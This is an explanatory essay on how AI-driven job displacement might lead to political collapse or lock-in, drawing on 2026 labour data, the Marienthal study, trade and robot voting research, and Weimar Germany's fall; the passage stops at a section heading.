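# How mass economic displacement could lead to political collapse or lock-in

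## What would displacement have to do to cause collapse or lock-in?

Economic displacement happens when machines take over work and the people who did it, or would have been hired to do it, have no comparable work to move to. Economists have argued about it since the early nineteenth century, when English textile workers smashed the machines that undercut their wages. For most of that time they argued about jobs and pay. Now that companies sell AI systems that can write, program and answer customers, economists and AI researchers also argue about whether a country could keep its democracy, or even a working government, if a large part of its population could no longer earn a living.

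People who worry about mass economic displacement fear different outcomes. Some expect angry voters to elect a strongman. Others expect a revolt, or a state that runs out of money because it relies on taxing wages that people no longer earn. Still others imagine a rich and orderly country whose government no longer needs its citizens and slowly stops listening to them. A remedy for one outcome can be useless against another, and the evidence for them ranges from careful statistical work to conjecture.

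### Collapse, backsliding and lock-in

Political collapse can mean that a state loses the ability to govern, as Somalia's did in 1991, or that a dictatorship replaces a democracy, as in Chile in 1973. One can happen without the other. Under the generals, Chile kept its state capacity, meaning its government's ability to raise revenue, deliver services and enforce its decisions.

Democratic backsliding is slower. Elected leaders gradually weaken the courts, the press, the legislature and elections, often by legal means, so there is no clear date when democracy ends. Backsliding can end in dictatorship, stop partway, or reverse if voters remove the leader while they still can.

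Lock-in is a political outcome that the people who lose from it have no practical way to reverse for generations or longer. Every ordinary remedy (voting, striking, rebelling, emigrating, waiting for the ruler to die) has stopped working. Lock-in can happen without violence or a dictator.

Few of the disasters that people associate with unemployment come close to political collapse or lock-in. A government can survive riots, as Britain's did when the army put down the machine breakers and Parliament went on sitting. A collapse can also be reversed. Chileans voted against another term for their dictator in 1988 and had an elected president again by 1990, seventeen years after the coup. The dictatorship was a catastrophe for those who lived and died under it, but it ended. An argument that AI will cause unrest therefore falls far short of showing that it will cause something permanent, and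 writers on the subject often slide from the first claim to the second.

### The chain from job losses to a lasting outcome

Each pathway from displacement to a political outcome is a chain of causes with four parts. First, people lose work. Second, the loss changes votes, public order, the division of income, public money, or leverage, which is the power people hold because others need their work, taxes, military service or obedience. Third, that change causes a political event. Fourth, something has to stop those who lose out from undoing it.

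| Pathway | What displacement changes first | Political event | What could make it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Workers who lose jobs, or fear losing them, turn against established parties | An elected strongman takes office and backsliding begins | Loyal courts, a tame press, unfair elections |
| Order | Protest turns into riot or revolt | The state loses control, or rulers suspend democracy to keep it | Surveillance and policing that need few people |
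| Inequality | The labour share falls: less of national income pays for work and more goes to owners of capital | The wealthy gain control over policy | Fortunes that keep buying influence |
| Public money | Tax receipts from wages shrink while claims for relief grow | The state cannot pay for services or order | Debt and lost state capacity |
| Leverage | Rulers need citizens' work, taxes and soldiers less | Rulers ignore or withdraw citizens' rights | Citizens have nothing left to withhold |

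Some AI researchers call the leverage pathway gradual disempowerment. Unlike the other pathways, it does not require a crisis.

A pathway from displacement to collapse or lock-in can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If a pathway had four steps, and each had a 50% chance of happening once the one before it had happened, the chance of all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The overall risk is higher than the risk from any one pathway, because there are several and one can make another more likely. For example, a government that runs short of money cannot pay relief, and people without relief are more likely to vote for a strongman or to riot.

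If a government replaced every lost wage with a generous monthly payment, it might well stop job loss from causing anger, and so weaken the votes and order pathways. But the payment would not restore citizens' leverage, because they would depend on the government without the government depending on them.

### Three grades of evidence, and how researchers get at cause

History supports some of these links much better than others, and three grades mark the difference.

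- A link is observed if it has followed job losses in the past. English farm labourers who lost their winter work to threshing machines rioted and broke the machines in 1830, so the step from displacement to riot is observed.
- A link is extrapolated if it has appeared only with another cause, or at a smaller scale. Some governments that live on oil revenue hardly tax their citizens and give them little say. Whether revenue from AI would have the same effect is a guess from a similar case.
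- A link is speculative if it has never yet appeared. No ruler has had machines that could replace the workers, the taxpayers and the soldiers all at once.

A pathway is only as well supported as its weakest link, so one with three observed links and a speculative fourth is still a speculative account of lock-in.

Even when researchers find a link, it is hard to know whether job losses caused the outcome. Towns that lose factories may already have had poverty, bad government or angry residents. Researchers cannot destroy half a country's jobs as an experiment, so they look for situations that come close to one.

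The simplest way to estimate the political effect of job losses is to compare places. If extremist parties gained ten points in towns that lost many jobs and four points in similar towns that lost few, the job losses may have caused the extra six points. This works only if support for those parties would otherwise have changed by about the same amount in both groups of towns. To test this, researchers check whether it changed similarly in earlier years.

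A natural experiment strengthens the comparison because an outside event determines which places suffer, for reasons unconnected with their politics. In 1826 China's Qing government began to move tax grain by sea instead of along the Grand Canal. Counties on the canal lost trade and work, while counties further away did not. The government did not choose the counties by how rebellious they were, so a later difference in rebellion between the two groups is easier to attribute to the lost work.

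When no single event determines which places lose jobs, researchers can use an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a place's politics only through its effect on job losses. For example, farmers bought more threshing machines where the soil suited wheat. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 in every 100 wheat parishes had machines and 14 had riots, while 10 in every 100 other parishes had machines and 8 had riots. If soil affects riots only through machines, the 6 extra riots must come from the 20 extra parishes with machines. Dividing 6 by 20 gives 0.3, so a machine raised the chance of a riot by 30 percentage points. But that assumption could be wrong. If wheat areas also had lower wages or harsher landlords, the estimate would include their effects as well.

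All three methods need many cases, so they work best on the early links in the chain, such as votes and riots, which can be studied across thousands of parishes, counties and electoral districts. Germany in 1933 is a single case, and there is no clear case of lock-in through automation. The evidence is therefore weaker for the later links, where the stakes are higher.

### How much displacement AI has caused by late 2026

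Cause is also hard to establish in the data on AI and jobs. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. The Stanford economists sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, then tracked employment in each fifth.

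They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. About half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the 19% does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job.

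The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they laid many off. It is widest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their findings describe the gap but do not prove what caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

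*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports an effect closer to displacement in the full sense. Among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points. Earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors, so even some of those who found jobs did not find comparable work.

Estimates of the job shortfall in office work as a whole depend heavily on which past trend they project forward. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of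 the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The joint report lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. Levanon's earlier *Three Million Missing Jobs* extended the faster trend of 2015 to 2019 and found a shortfall twice as large. Both shortfalls measure the gap between actual employment and a projected trend, not the number of people who lost jobs.

Evidence from outside the United States points to smaller effects. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 contracts a year. But fewer contracts also ended, so some of the missing hires may reflect fewer people leaving. Total employment at firms that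 use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. In Canada, the national statistics agency found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

The headline US labour figures look mostly calm. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that it fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 1 million over the year. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so displacement through reduced hiring could grow for some time without moving it much. Retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force. Layoffs, at 1% of employment a month, are near historic lows. Job openings in October were at their highest rate since May 2024,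 but the hiring rate did not move. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, traces much of the rise in openings to finance and professional services, two fields that look vulnerable to AI.

So mass displacement, the first step in every pathway, has not happened. A shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is under 1% of the American labour force, whereas about a quarter of the labour force was out of work in 1933. The payroll data indicate that AI has probably begun to close off some entry-level office jobs in the United States, but nobody has yet established how many.

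### Why economists worry anyway

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement titled "We Must Act Now". Brynjolfsson organised it with the economists Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. According to the statement, AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and might transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The text, quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), lists large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. The signatories were asking governments and companies to prepare for displacement, not reporting that it had begun. Their number is evidence of how seriously economists take the possibility, but not of how likely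 it is. A survey of economists earlier that year gives a better idea of the odds they assign. According to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, most expected growth to stay near its historical pattern. They thought very rapid progress in AI was unlikely but plausible, and expected that it would increase inequality and eliminate millions of jobs if it happened.

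The case for treating AI as more than another round of automation rests on four supposed differences.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) stresses speed most. In it, Korinek contrasts the decades that societies had to adapt to steam, electricity and computers with the few years that AI may allow. Speed matters politically because retraining, new industries and new welfare programmes all take time, while elections come every few years regardless. Yet adoption can lag far behind capability. In June 2026, DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics directorate, still described firms' use of AI as modest, and added that some employers use AI as an excuse for redundancies they would have made anyway.

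The second factor is breadth, or how many kinds of work are displaced at once. The policy brief *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026) points out that earlier machines mostly took over manual and routine tasks, whereas generative AI extends to cognitive, non-routine ones. A laid-off weaver's children could become clerks. If AI displaces clerks, programmers and lawyers together, and robots then displace warehouse workers, people will have fewer other kinds of work to move into. Broad displacement would also spread the losses to educated, well-connected people who know how to organise, which might make either political trouble or a generous response more likely.

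The political effects of displacement also depend on whether it is permanent. Past waves of technology left employment high and raised real wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to the generality of human ability, since people could always do something that the new machine could not. Whether this continues depends on how general AI becomes. If it can learn each new task as quickly as people can, and at lower cost, displacement would not pass like a recession, and workers would lose leverage as well as wages. If people keep some work, because machines do it badly or because customers want a person, AI would look more like earlier technologies.

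The last difference is that output might rise while jobs fall. In the Great Depression both fell, so governments had less to distribute just as more people needed help. With AI doing the work, national income could grow as wages shrank. The money for relief would then exist, but the owners of the AI would hold it. This makes state bankruptcy less likely, provided the government can tax those owners. It also makes possible the outcome with the least precedent, in which a state grows richer while its citizens lose bargaining power.

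Each of these differences is an assumption. The payroll data cover less than four years of generative AI and one clearly affected age group, which is too little to tell a permanent change from a slow adjustment.

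## How do people who lose their work, or fear losing it, behave politically?

Researchers have described three political responses to losing work. Some people withdraw from politics, some demand taxes and benefits that redistribute money from those who gain to those who lose, and some turn to radical or anti-establishment parties.

People withdraw from politics because losing a job takes away their income, their daily routine and the colleagues they used to talk politics with, and often leaves them ashamed. They demand redistribution out of material interest. Someone whose wage is at risk has more use for unemployment benefits than someone whose wage is safe, which ought to help parties of the left. Material interest explains the turn to radical parties less well, because many of those that gain are on the right and do not promise much more welfare. The usual explanation is loss of status.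 A job gives people a place in the social order, and those who feel they are losing it may prefer a party that promises to restore the old order.

In the votes pathway, the outcome depends largely on which response is most common. Withdrawal from politics reduces the pressure on whoever is in power. Demands for redistribution may produce relief. Support for radical parties could put a strongman in office, and withdrawal can also help him win if the people who stay home used to vote for moderates.

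### An unemployed town in Austria

In the early 1930s Austria's Social Democrats were arguing about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. Their leader, Otto Bauer, suggested that a group of young Viennese researchers study the question in Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people south-east of Vienna, where the textile mill had shut down from the summer of 1929. Ten psychologists did the fieldwork over the winter of 1931–32, when only about one family in five had a member with a regular wage. They handed out clothes, ran a sewing class and held medical consultations, which gave them a reason to be in people's homes. The resulting book, *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, was published in German in 1933 and became a classic of social research.

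Marienthal had been a very political place, where party meetings sometimes ended in fist fights. The researchers counted what was left of that life.

| What they counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from the workers' library | 1929–31 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper | 1927–30 | −60% |
| Social Democratic Party membership | 1927–31 | −33% |
| German nationalist athletic club membership | 1927–31 | −52% |
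| Social Democratic cremation society membership | 1927–31 | +19% |

Cost does not explain the declines in library borrowing, newspaper subscriptions and party membership. The library had abolished its borrowing fee, the newspaper had a special rate for the unemployed, and the parties had cut their dues to almost nothing. A lighter newspaper with the same politics cost more than twice as much and lost only 27% of its subscribers. In Lazarsfeld's *An unemployed village* (1932), a short account published before the book, people no longer read the newspaper even when they got it free. The cremation society did grow, because it spared families a funeral bill.

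Voting hardly changed between 1929 and 1932. Turnout was 92% in both years, and the Social Democrats' share went from 80% to 79%. But Austrian law required people to vote, so the turnout figures cannot show how many would otherwise have stayed at home. Communists and other small parties rose from 3% to 6%, the only sign of a radical turn in the results. A branch of the Nazi party had just opened, and Jahoda and colleagues declined to predict its effect.

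Hostility persisted but became personal. The number of anonymous letters accusing neighbours of working while drawing relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of those 28 were unfounded.

Lazarsfeld also sorted the inhabitants by attitude. He classed 14% as unbroken, with an average monthly income of 34 schillings; 47% as resigned, with 30; and 39% as broken, with 23. Relief payments shrank the longer a person was out of work, so he expected the resigned to become broken. If income kept people from breaking, better relief would have left more of them able to take part in politics. But he could not rule out that the more resilient families were also better at finding money.

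The Marienthal study covers one village and doesn't compare it with a similar village where people still had work. Some of the decline came from people moving away, and some of the counts start in 1927, before the mill closed. The researchers also counted clubs and newspapers, so they could have missed protest elsewhere. But their evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that mass unemployment by itself turns people into revolutionaries.

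### How much job loss lowers turnout

Modern surveys have found a pattern similar to Marienthal's, though the effects are modest. The sociologist Leo Azzollini found that people across Europe who had ever lost a job, even if they had since found another, were 9% less likely to vote than people who had never been unemployed, according to the University of Oxford's *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says Oxford study*.

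In such comparisons between different people, those who lose jobs may have cared less about politics to begin with. *Doubly disadvantaged* (2023) addresses this by using British surveys that followed the same people between 1991 and 2020 to compare each person's voting after unemployment with their own earlier record. Unemployment lowered turnout by about 5% of a standard deviation, which is a little over two percentage points where 70% of people vote. The effect is larger among the young, who have had less time to form the habit of voting.

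Political scientists dispute whether hardship can also mobilise people. Azzollini's figures suggest that this depends on how many others are out of work. Past job loss cut the likelihood of voting by 13% where unemployment was low, but by only 6% where it was very high. This is probably because people who are out of work while their neighbours have jobs tend to blame themselves, and candidates ignore them. When many people are out of work, candidates campaign on unemployment, and the unemployed can blame the government. If AI displaced people on a large scale, they might withdraw from politics less than today's unemployed do. Even in the worst-hit areas, however, the unemployed vote less than others.

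### What Chinese imports and industrial robots did to voting

The strongest evidence that economic change can move votes towards the radical right comes from trade and from factory robots, not from AI.

In 2020, the economists David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi published the leading study of how trade affects voting. They looked at American elections from 2000 to 2016, when imports from China grew quickly and hurt some places, such as counties that made furniture, far more than others, such as those that made aircraft. To keep local conditions from distorting the result, they used the growth of Chinese sales of the same goods to other rich countries as an instrumental variable.

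Places with more import competition became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress, watched more Fox News and shifted towards the Republican candidate for president. Among these places, counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while counties where minorities formed the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. The economists called this evidence strong but not definitive. In a separate note on the 2016 election, they calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast and nothing else had changed, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. The vote in those states was so close that a small shift would have changed the result.

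Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig did similar work on robots in 2021, covering 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Their main difficulty was that a person's current job is a poor guide to whether robots have harmed them. A welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would count as a driver. So they estimated each person's vulnerability in three steps:

- They worked out how likely someone of that background would have been to hold each occupation in the labour market as it was before robots spread.
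- They weighted each occupation by how easily machines could do it.
- They multiplied the result by how fast that country was installing robots in that year.

More vulnerable people were more likely to support the radical right, parties that combine nationalism with hostility to immigration and the political establishment. This held after the researchers accounted for trade, hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and fear of losing status. Effects in this line of research are usually small. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) reports that feeling or being exposed to automation typically shifts support for a party by two or three percentage points.

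Robots do not always have this effect on a whole region. German regions that installed more of them gained more service and office jobs than they lost in factories. People who train for those jobs tend to hold progressive views and vote for established parties, and their votes outweighed the anger of those who lost out. If AI took over the office jobs as well, this offsetting effect would weaken.

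AI may also differ politically from trade. Imports come from a foreign country, which gives a nationalist party someone to blame. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which voters rewarded candidates for promising to protect workers from offshoring, but not in the same way for promising to protect them from automation and AI.

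### What researchers have found about AI so far

Knotz's evidence, which comes closest to the robot studies, is a survey of 27 countries from October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. About a third of respondents, graduates and non-graduates alike, thought that a robot, software or AI would probably replace them within five years. Graduates who thought so were about three points more likely to support the populist right than other graduates. They were also about two points less likely to support the left, but that difference was statistically reliable only in some versions of the analysis. Among people without degrees, feeling replaceable made no significant difference, which is puzzling because so many studies had found that it did among factory workers.

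The newest large survey, *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), found that workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them did not have a significantly greater intention to vote for a right-wing or populist party. This was true whether they most valued pay, purpose, company or status in their jobs. Jacobs questioned 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2026.

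People who expected AI to replace them had a slightly more positive view of its effect on politics than people who did not. Many of them seem to be enthusiastic about AI. Among those who expected replacement, around half of those who valued their work mainly for purpose, companionship or status thought AI would be good for the supply of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay.

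Jacobs found, however, that people who expected AI to damage jobs across their whole industry were much more pessimistic about its effect on politics, especially if they valued their work for more than the money. In Britain they were also more likely to call the political and economic system rigged. So a sense that one's industry is in decline may matter more than expectations about one's own job.

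These results are tentative. The survey collected answers at only one point in time, so pessimism about politics could just as well cause pessimism about AI. In the Indian sample, 77% are graduates, a far higher share than in India as a whole. Jacobs works partly at Google DeepMind, an AI developer that also supported the survey.

Experiments can show which way cause runs because researchers assign people to conditions at random. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had 1,041 British adults do three writing and reasoning tasks in mid-2023, with half of the adults using ChatGPT. Using it made people no more afraid for their jobs and more positive about AI. But it also made them more supportive of job guarantees and retraining, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025). The researchers attribute this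 to concern for others, since the participants did not feel threatened themselves.

Battiston and colleagues tested political messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Without any message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Reading a pessimistic political statement raised the demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the messages did not make people keener to act when the researchers offered them real petitions on Change.org. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, and about 3% did.

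### Why opinions have moved so little

Some researchers find little change in political attitudes partly because they measure support for redistribution, and so may miss a shift towards restricting the technology. In one experiment that Battiston and colleagues describe, workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. They became more supportive of taxing automation and regulating AI, but not of ordinary redistribution.

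Another reason is that few people have lost anything yet, and those who might cannot easily tell that they are at risk. Models of which occupations AI threatens disagree widely, and *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) suggests this disagreement may explain why public opinion has not settled. Without an obvious group of victims, messages about AI and jobs are about what might happen to someone in the future, possibly the person hearing them.

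Politicians have also given worried voters little choice. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026. Even in 2026, less than 1% of speeches were about AI and work. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55% concerned investment in AI and its adoption, 22% regulation or restriction, 21% training and 2% compensation for those who lose out. The radical left favoured restriction more than any other party family did. The radical right, which gained votes from the disruption caused by robots and trade, mostly talked about AI as an opportunity for the nation.

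The votes pathway is missing a part, because the radical right is not offering displaced workers a way to punish the establishment over AI. These parties could change their position quickly if it benefited them, and Chueri and Törnberg list this among the ways visible job losses might alter the debate. Voters also would not need to blame AI for their situation to support the radical right. Robot-exposed workers who backed it were mostly hearing about immigration and national decline, not about robots.

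### Losing a job and fearing for one's standing

Studies of unemployment find people dropping out of politics, while studies of populism find them voting in anger. Much of this apparent contradiction arises because the studies cover different people. People who have lost their jobs have usually also lost the means and the confidence to take part. People who fear losing their standing have a grievance, but they also still have an income, colleagues and the habit of voting. In Germany in the early 1930s, too, the Nazis drew more of their support from people who still had something to lose than from the unemployed.

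The political scientist Thomas Kurer argued in 2020 that relative decline, more than hardship, turns workers in routine jobs towards the populist right. Their pay may be steady while other occupations overtake theirs in income and respect. This would explain why welfare payments have not reliably kept threatened workers away from populist parties, since payments replace lost income but do not restore respect. Knotz tested the rival explanation, that threatened graduates like the populist right's policies on benefits, and found that it accounts for only a small part of the shift. But Knotz had no measure of status or of authoritarian attitudes, so this finding supports the status explanation mostly by weakening its rival. Anelli and colleagues, who did take account of status threat, still found an effect of robots. Both economic interest and status probably play a part.

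Jacobs's survey shows that a payment would not replace everything people get from work. One worker in five would refuse to give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary, and the share was almost the same among low and high earners. People who valued their work for its purpose were the most reluctant. Those who worked for status asked for the least, 74% of their salary on average. The likely reason is that they expected to regain their standing elsewhere, as 55% of them planned to look for other paid work or start a business. If AI displaced people from many occupations at once, that expectation would fail, and this group might become the angriest.

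If this distinction is right, the political danger may not grow in step with unemployment. Early in a displacement, few people have lost their jobs but many more fear losing theirs, so anger could peak well before job losses do.

### If educated office workers go first

Until recently, new technology helped graduates. In Britain between 1997 and 2017, the spread of computers raised the pay of workers with middling and higher education, who then became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. If AI leaves many graduates worse off, established parties could lose some of their most dependable voters. Knotz's three-point shift may be an early sign of this.

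It is less clear whether these educated workers could organise. They vote more than other workers, have savings and contacts, and know how to write to a newspaper or a minister. There are hints in the parliamentary speeches that these advantages already influence politicians. When politicians called for regulation of AI in connection with work, their most common subject was copyright and the protection of the media and creative industries, which made up 36% of such content. Safeguards against job losses in general made up 27%, and limits on software that manages workers 13%. Writers, musicians and broadcasters have unions and rights organisations that were lobbying before AI arrived. Other educated workers might get a hearing as quickly if they organise.

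Most office workers, however, have no such organizations to support them. Young Americans who now struggle to get a first office job have no shared workplace to gather at and no colleagues to strike with. They are also at the age when unemployment most damages the habit of voting. Some older workers in the same occupations may gain from the change.

When the mill in Marienthal closed, its white-collar staff moved away, and the German nationalist glee club they had belonged to lost 62% of its members. People with qualifications can leave a declining town or industry individually, which helps them but weakens any movement that needed them. In the local branch of the Young Socialists, only 7 of the 37 members were unemployed, and one of its officers gave up politics when he lost his job.

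Educated office workers can probably organise better than the mill workers could, but mainly while most of them still have jobs. A profession that waits until it has lost most of its work would have to organise people who have already begun to withdraw.

Studies have linked job loss to lower turnout, and trade and robots to votes for the right, though both effects usually amount to a few percentage points. The claim that AI will move votes in the same way is an extrapolation from these findings, and the claim that a large displaced professional class would organise rather than withdraw is speculative.

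## Why did the Great Depression end democracy in Germany but not in Britain or the United States?

Robots and imports have usually moved votes by a few percentage points. In Germany, the Nazi Party's vote share rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, and its leader, Adolf Hitler, became head of government in January 1933. Within two months he had ended the Weimar Republic, a democracy only fourteen years old. About a third of German workers were unemployed at the time because of the Great Depression, the worldwide slump that began in 1929.

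Unemployment cannot fully explain the collapse of democracy in Germany, the example people most often cite when they argue that mass job losses could destroy a democracy. The United States had a slump about as deep as Germany's and remained a democracy, as did Britain and Sweden, where the slump was milder.

### From slump to dictatorship

German output shrank by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1932, according to *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008). Early in that decline, in March 1930, the last government with a democratic majority in parliament resigned because its parties could not agree on unemployment insurance. Germany had introduced the insurance in October 1927, when the economy was doing well, and by the winter of 1929–30 the fund was running out of money. The Social Democrats, the largest party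 in the coalition, wanted workers and employers to pay higher contributions, while the German People's Party, which was close to industry, wanted lower benefits.

President Paul von Hindenburg made Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party chancellor. Brüning had no majority, so he relied on Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president issue emergency decrees. Parliament could revoke a decree, and in July 1930 it revoked Brüning's first package of spending cuts and tax rises. Hindenburg dissolved parliament, and Brüning brought the package back by decree. In the September election, the Nazis became the second-largest party.

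| Election | Nazis (% of votes) | Communists | Social Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 29.8 |
| September 1930 | 18.3 | 13.1 | 24.5 |
| July 1932 | 37.3 | 14.3 | 21.6 |
| November 1932 | 33.1 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| March 1933 (not free) | 43.9 | 12.3 | 18.3 |

The Social Democrats feared that another election would strengthen Hitler further, so they let Brüning's later decrees stand. He issued three more large packages in 1931. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2017) recounts how these raised nearly every tax that the central government controlled, cut civil servants' pay and restricted relief. Brüning hoped that visible suffering would persuade the victors of the First World War to stop demanding reparations. Unemployment climbed from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932, and a banking crisis in July 1931 deepened the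 slump.

At the end of May 1932 Hindenburg dropped Brüning in favour of Franz von Papen, a conservative aristocrat with almost no support in parliament. In the July election the Nazis and the Communists together won more than half of the seats, so they could bring down any government, but they would never form one together. Hitler demanded to be chancellor, and Hindenburg refused.

Over the next few months, Papen introduced tax credits and subsidies for hiring, an international conference in Lausanne effectively cancelled reparations, and the economy showed signs of recovery. In November the Nazis lost two million votes.

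Hitler came to power anyway, because of decisions by a few conservatives around the president. General Kurt von Schleicher, who succeeded Papen, lasted less than two months as chancellor. Papen wanted to return to office and negotiated with Hitler. On 30 January 1933, Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. Papen and his allies expected to use Hitler's popularity while keeping control.

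In February, after a fire in the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties. Despite using violence against their opponents, the Nazis fell short of a majority at the March election and needed the 8% of the vote won by their conservative allies to reach one. Later that month, with the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed the cabinet to make laws without parliament. Only the Social Democrats voted against it.

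The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and Hitler took office while his vote was falling. The conservatives had reason to bargain with him because they had so few votes of their own, but they did not have to appoint him. Hindenburg had refused to do so five months earlier, when the party was stronger.

### Who voted for the Nazis

Because the ballot was secret and there were no reliable opinion polls, nobody knows directly how the unemployed voted. King and colleagues estimated it from the number of votes for each party and the number of people in each of five occupational groups in 681 districts. These totals limit how each group could have voted. For example, if 600 of a district's 1,000 voters voted Nazi and 500 of the 1,000 were self-employed, at least 100 of the self-employed must have voted Nazi, even if everyone else did. The researchers estimated the most likely figure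 within such limits using a statistical model of how the totals varied together across districts. They applied it separately to Protestant and Catholic areas with low, medium and high unemployment.

A party that gains votes nationally usually gains about the same amount in most social groups, so King and colleagues looked for groups whose votes shifted unusually far. In July 1932, about 31% of eligible voters chose the Nazis. Blue-collar and office workers in Protestant districts were no more likely than average to do so, and the unemployed were less likely. Unemployed people who turned against the government mostly chose the Communists or, in Protestant districts, the Social Democrats.

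The Nazis drew their most disproportionate support from the self-employed, such as shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers and lawyers. In Protestant districts, domestic servants and people who worked for their own families also leaned towards the party. King and colleagues call these groups the working poor. The slump had cut their incomes, often severely, but few were at risk of unemployment. Unemployment insurance did not help a shopkeeper whose customers had stopped buying, and the Communists wanted to abolish the private property that shops and farms depended on. The Nazis promised to protect small owners, attacked big business and in 1930 published a detailed programme for farmers.

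Protestants were nearly three times as likely as Catholics to support the Nazis. Servants and farm workers in Catholic areas often stayed with the Centre Party, which had the Church's backing and close ties to local welfare programmes.

The researchers also estimated how people changed their votes between 1930 and July 1932. In Protestant districts, about 85% of Communist voters stayed with their party and only 1 or 2% switched to the Nazis. But about half of those who had not voted in 1930, or had voted for a minor party, voted Nazi. Withdrawal from politics, the response that seemed most harmless in Marienthal, can therefore be temporary, and people who stay home in one election can turn out for a radical party in the next. The estimates do not show how many of the returning voters had lost their jobs.

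The direction of these findings is more reliable than their size. For each district, the model estimates 30 unknown numbers from 11 known ones. It implies that more than 90% of the self-employed in some Protestant areas voted Nazi, which is hard to believe. The self-employed in Catholic areas with high unemployment also leaned strongly towards the Social Democrats and the Centre, which goes against the theory. King and colleagues found no convincing reason for this.

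The evidence suggests that the unemployed did not vote for Hitler in unusually large numbers, but unemployment may still have helped him indirectly. People without wages stopped buying from shopkeepers and farmers, the cost of supporting them broke the governing coalition, and the slump discredited nearly every party that had governed. King and colleagues do not test these indirect effects. They assume that a slump of that size will drive voters away from the parties in power, and explain only which groups moved furthest.

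If companies replaced many office workers with AI, the angriest voters might similarly include café owners, builders and private tutors who still had work but had lost half their customers. A government that looked only at unemployment figures, or compensated only people who had lost their jobs, would miss them.

### Spending cuts and failing banks

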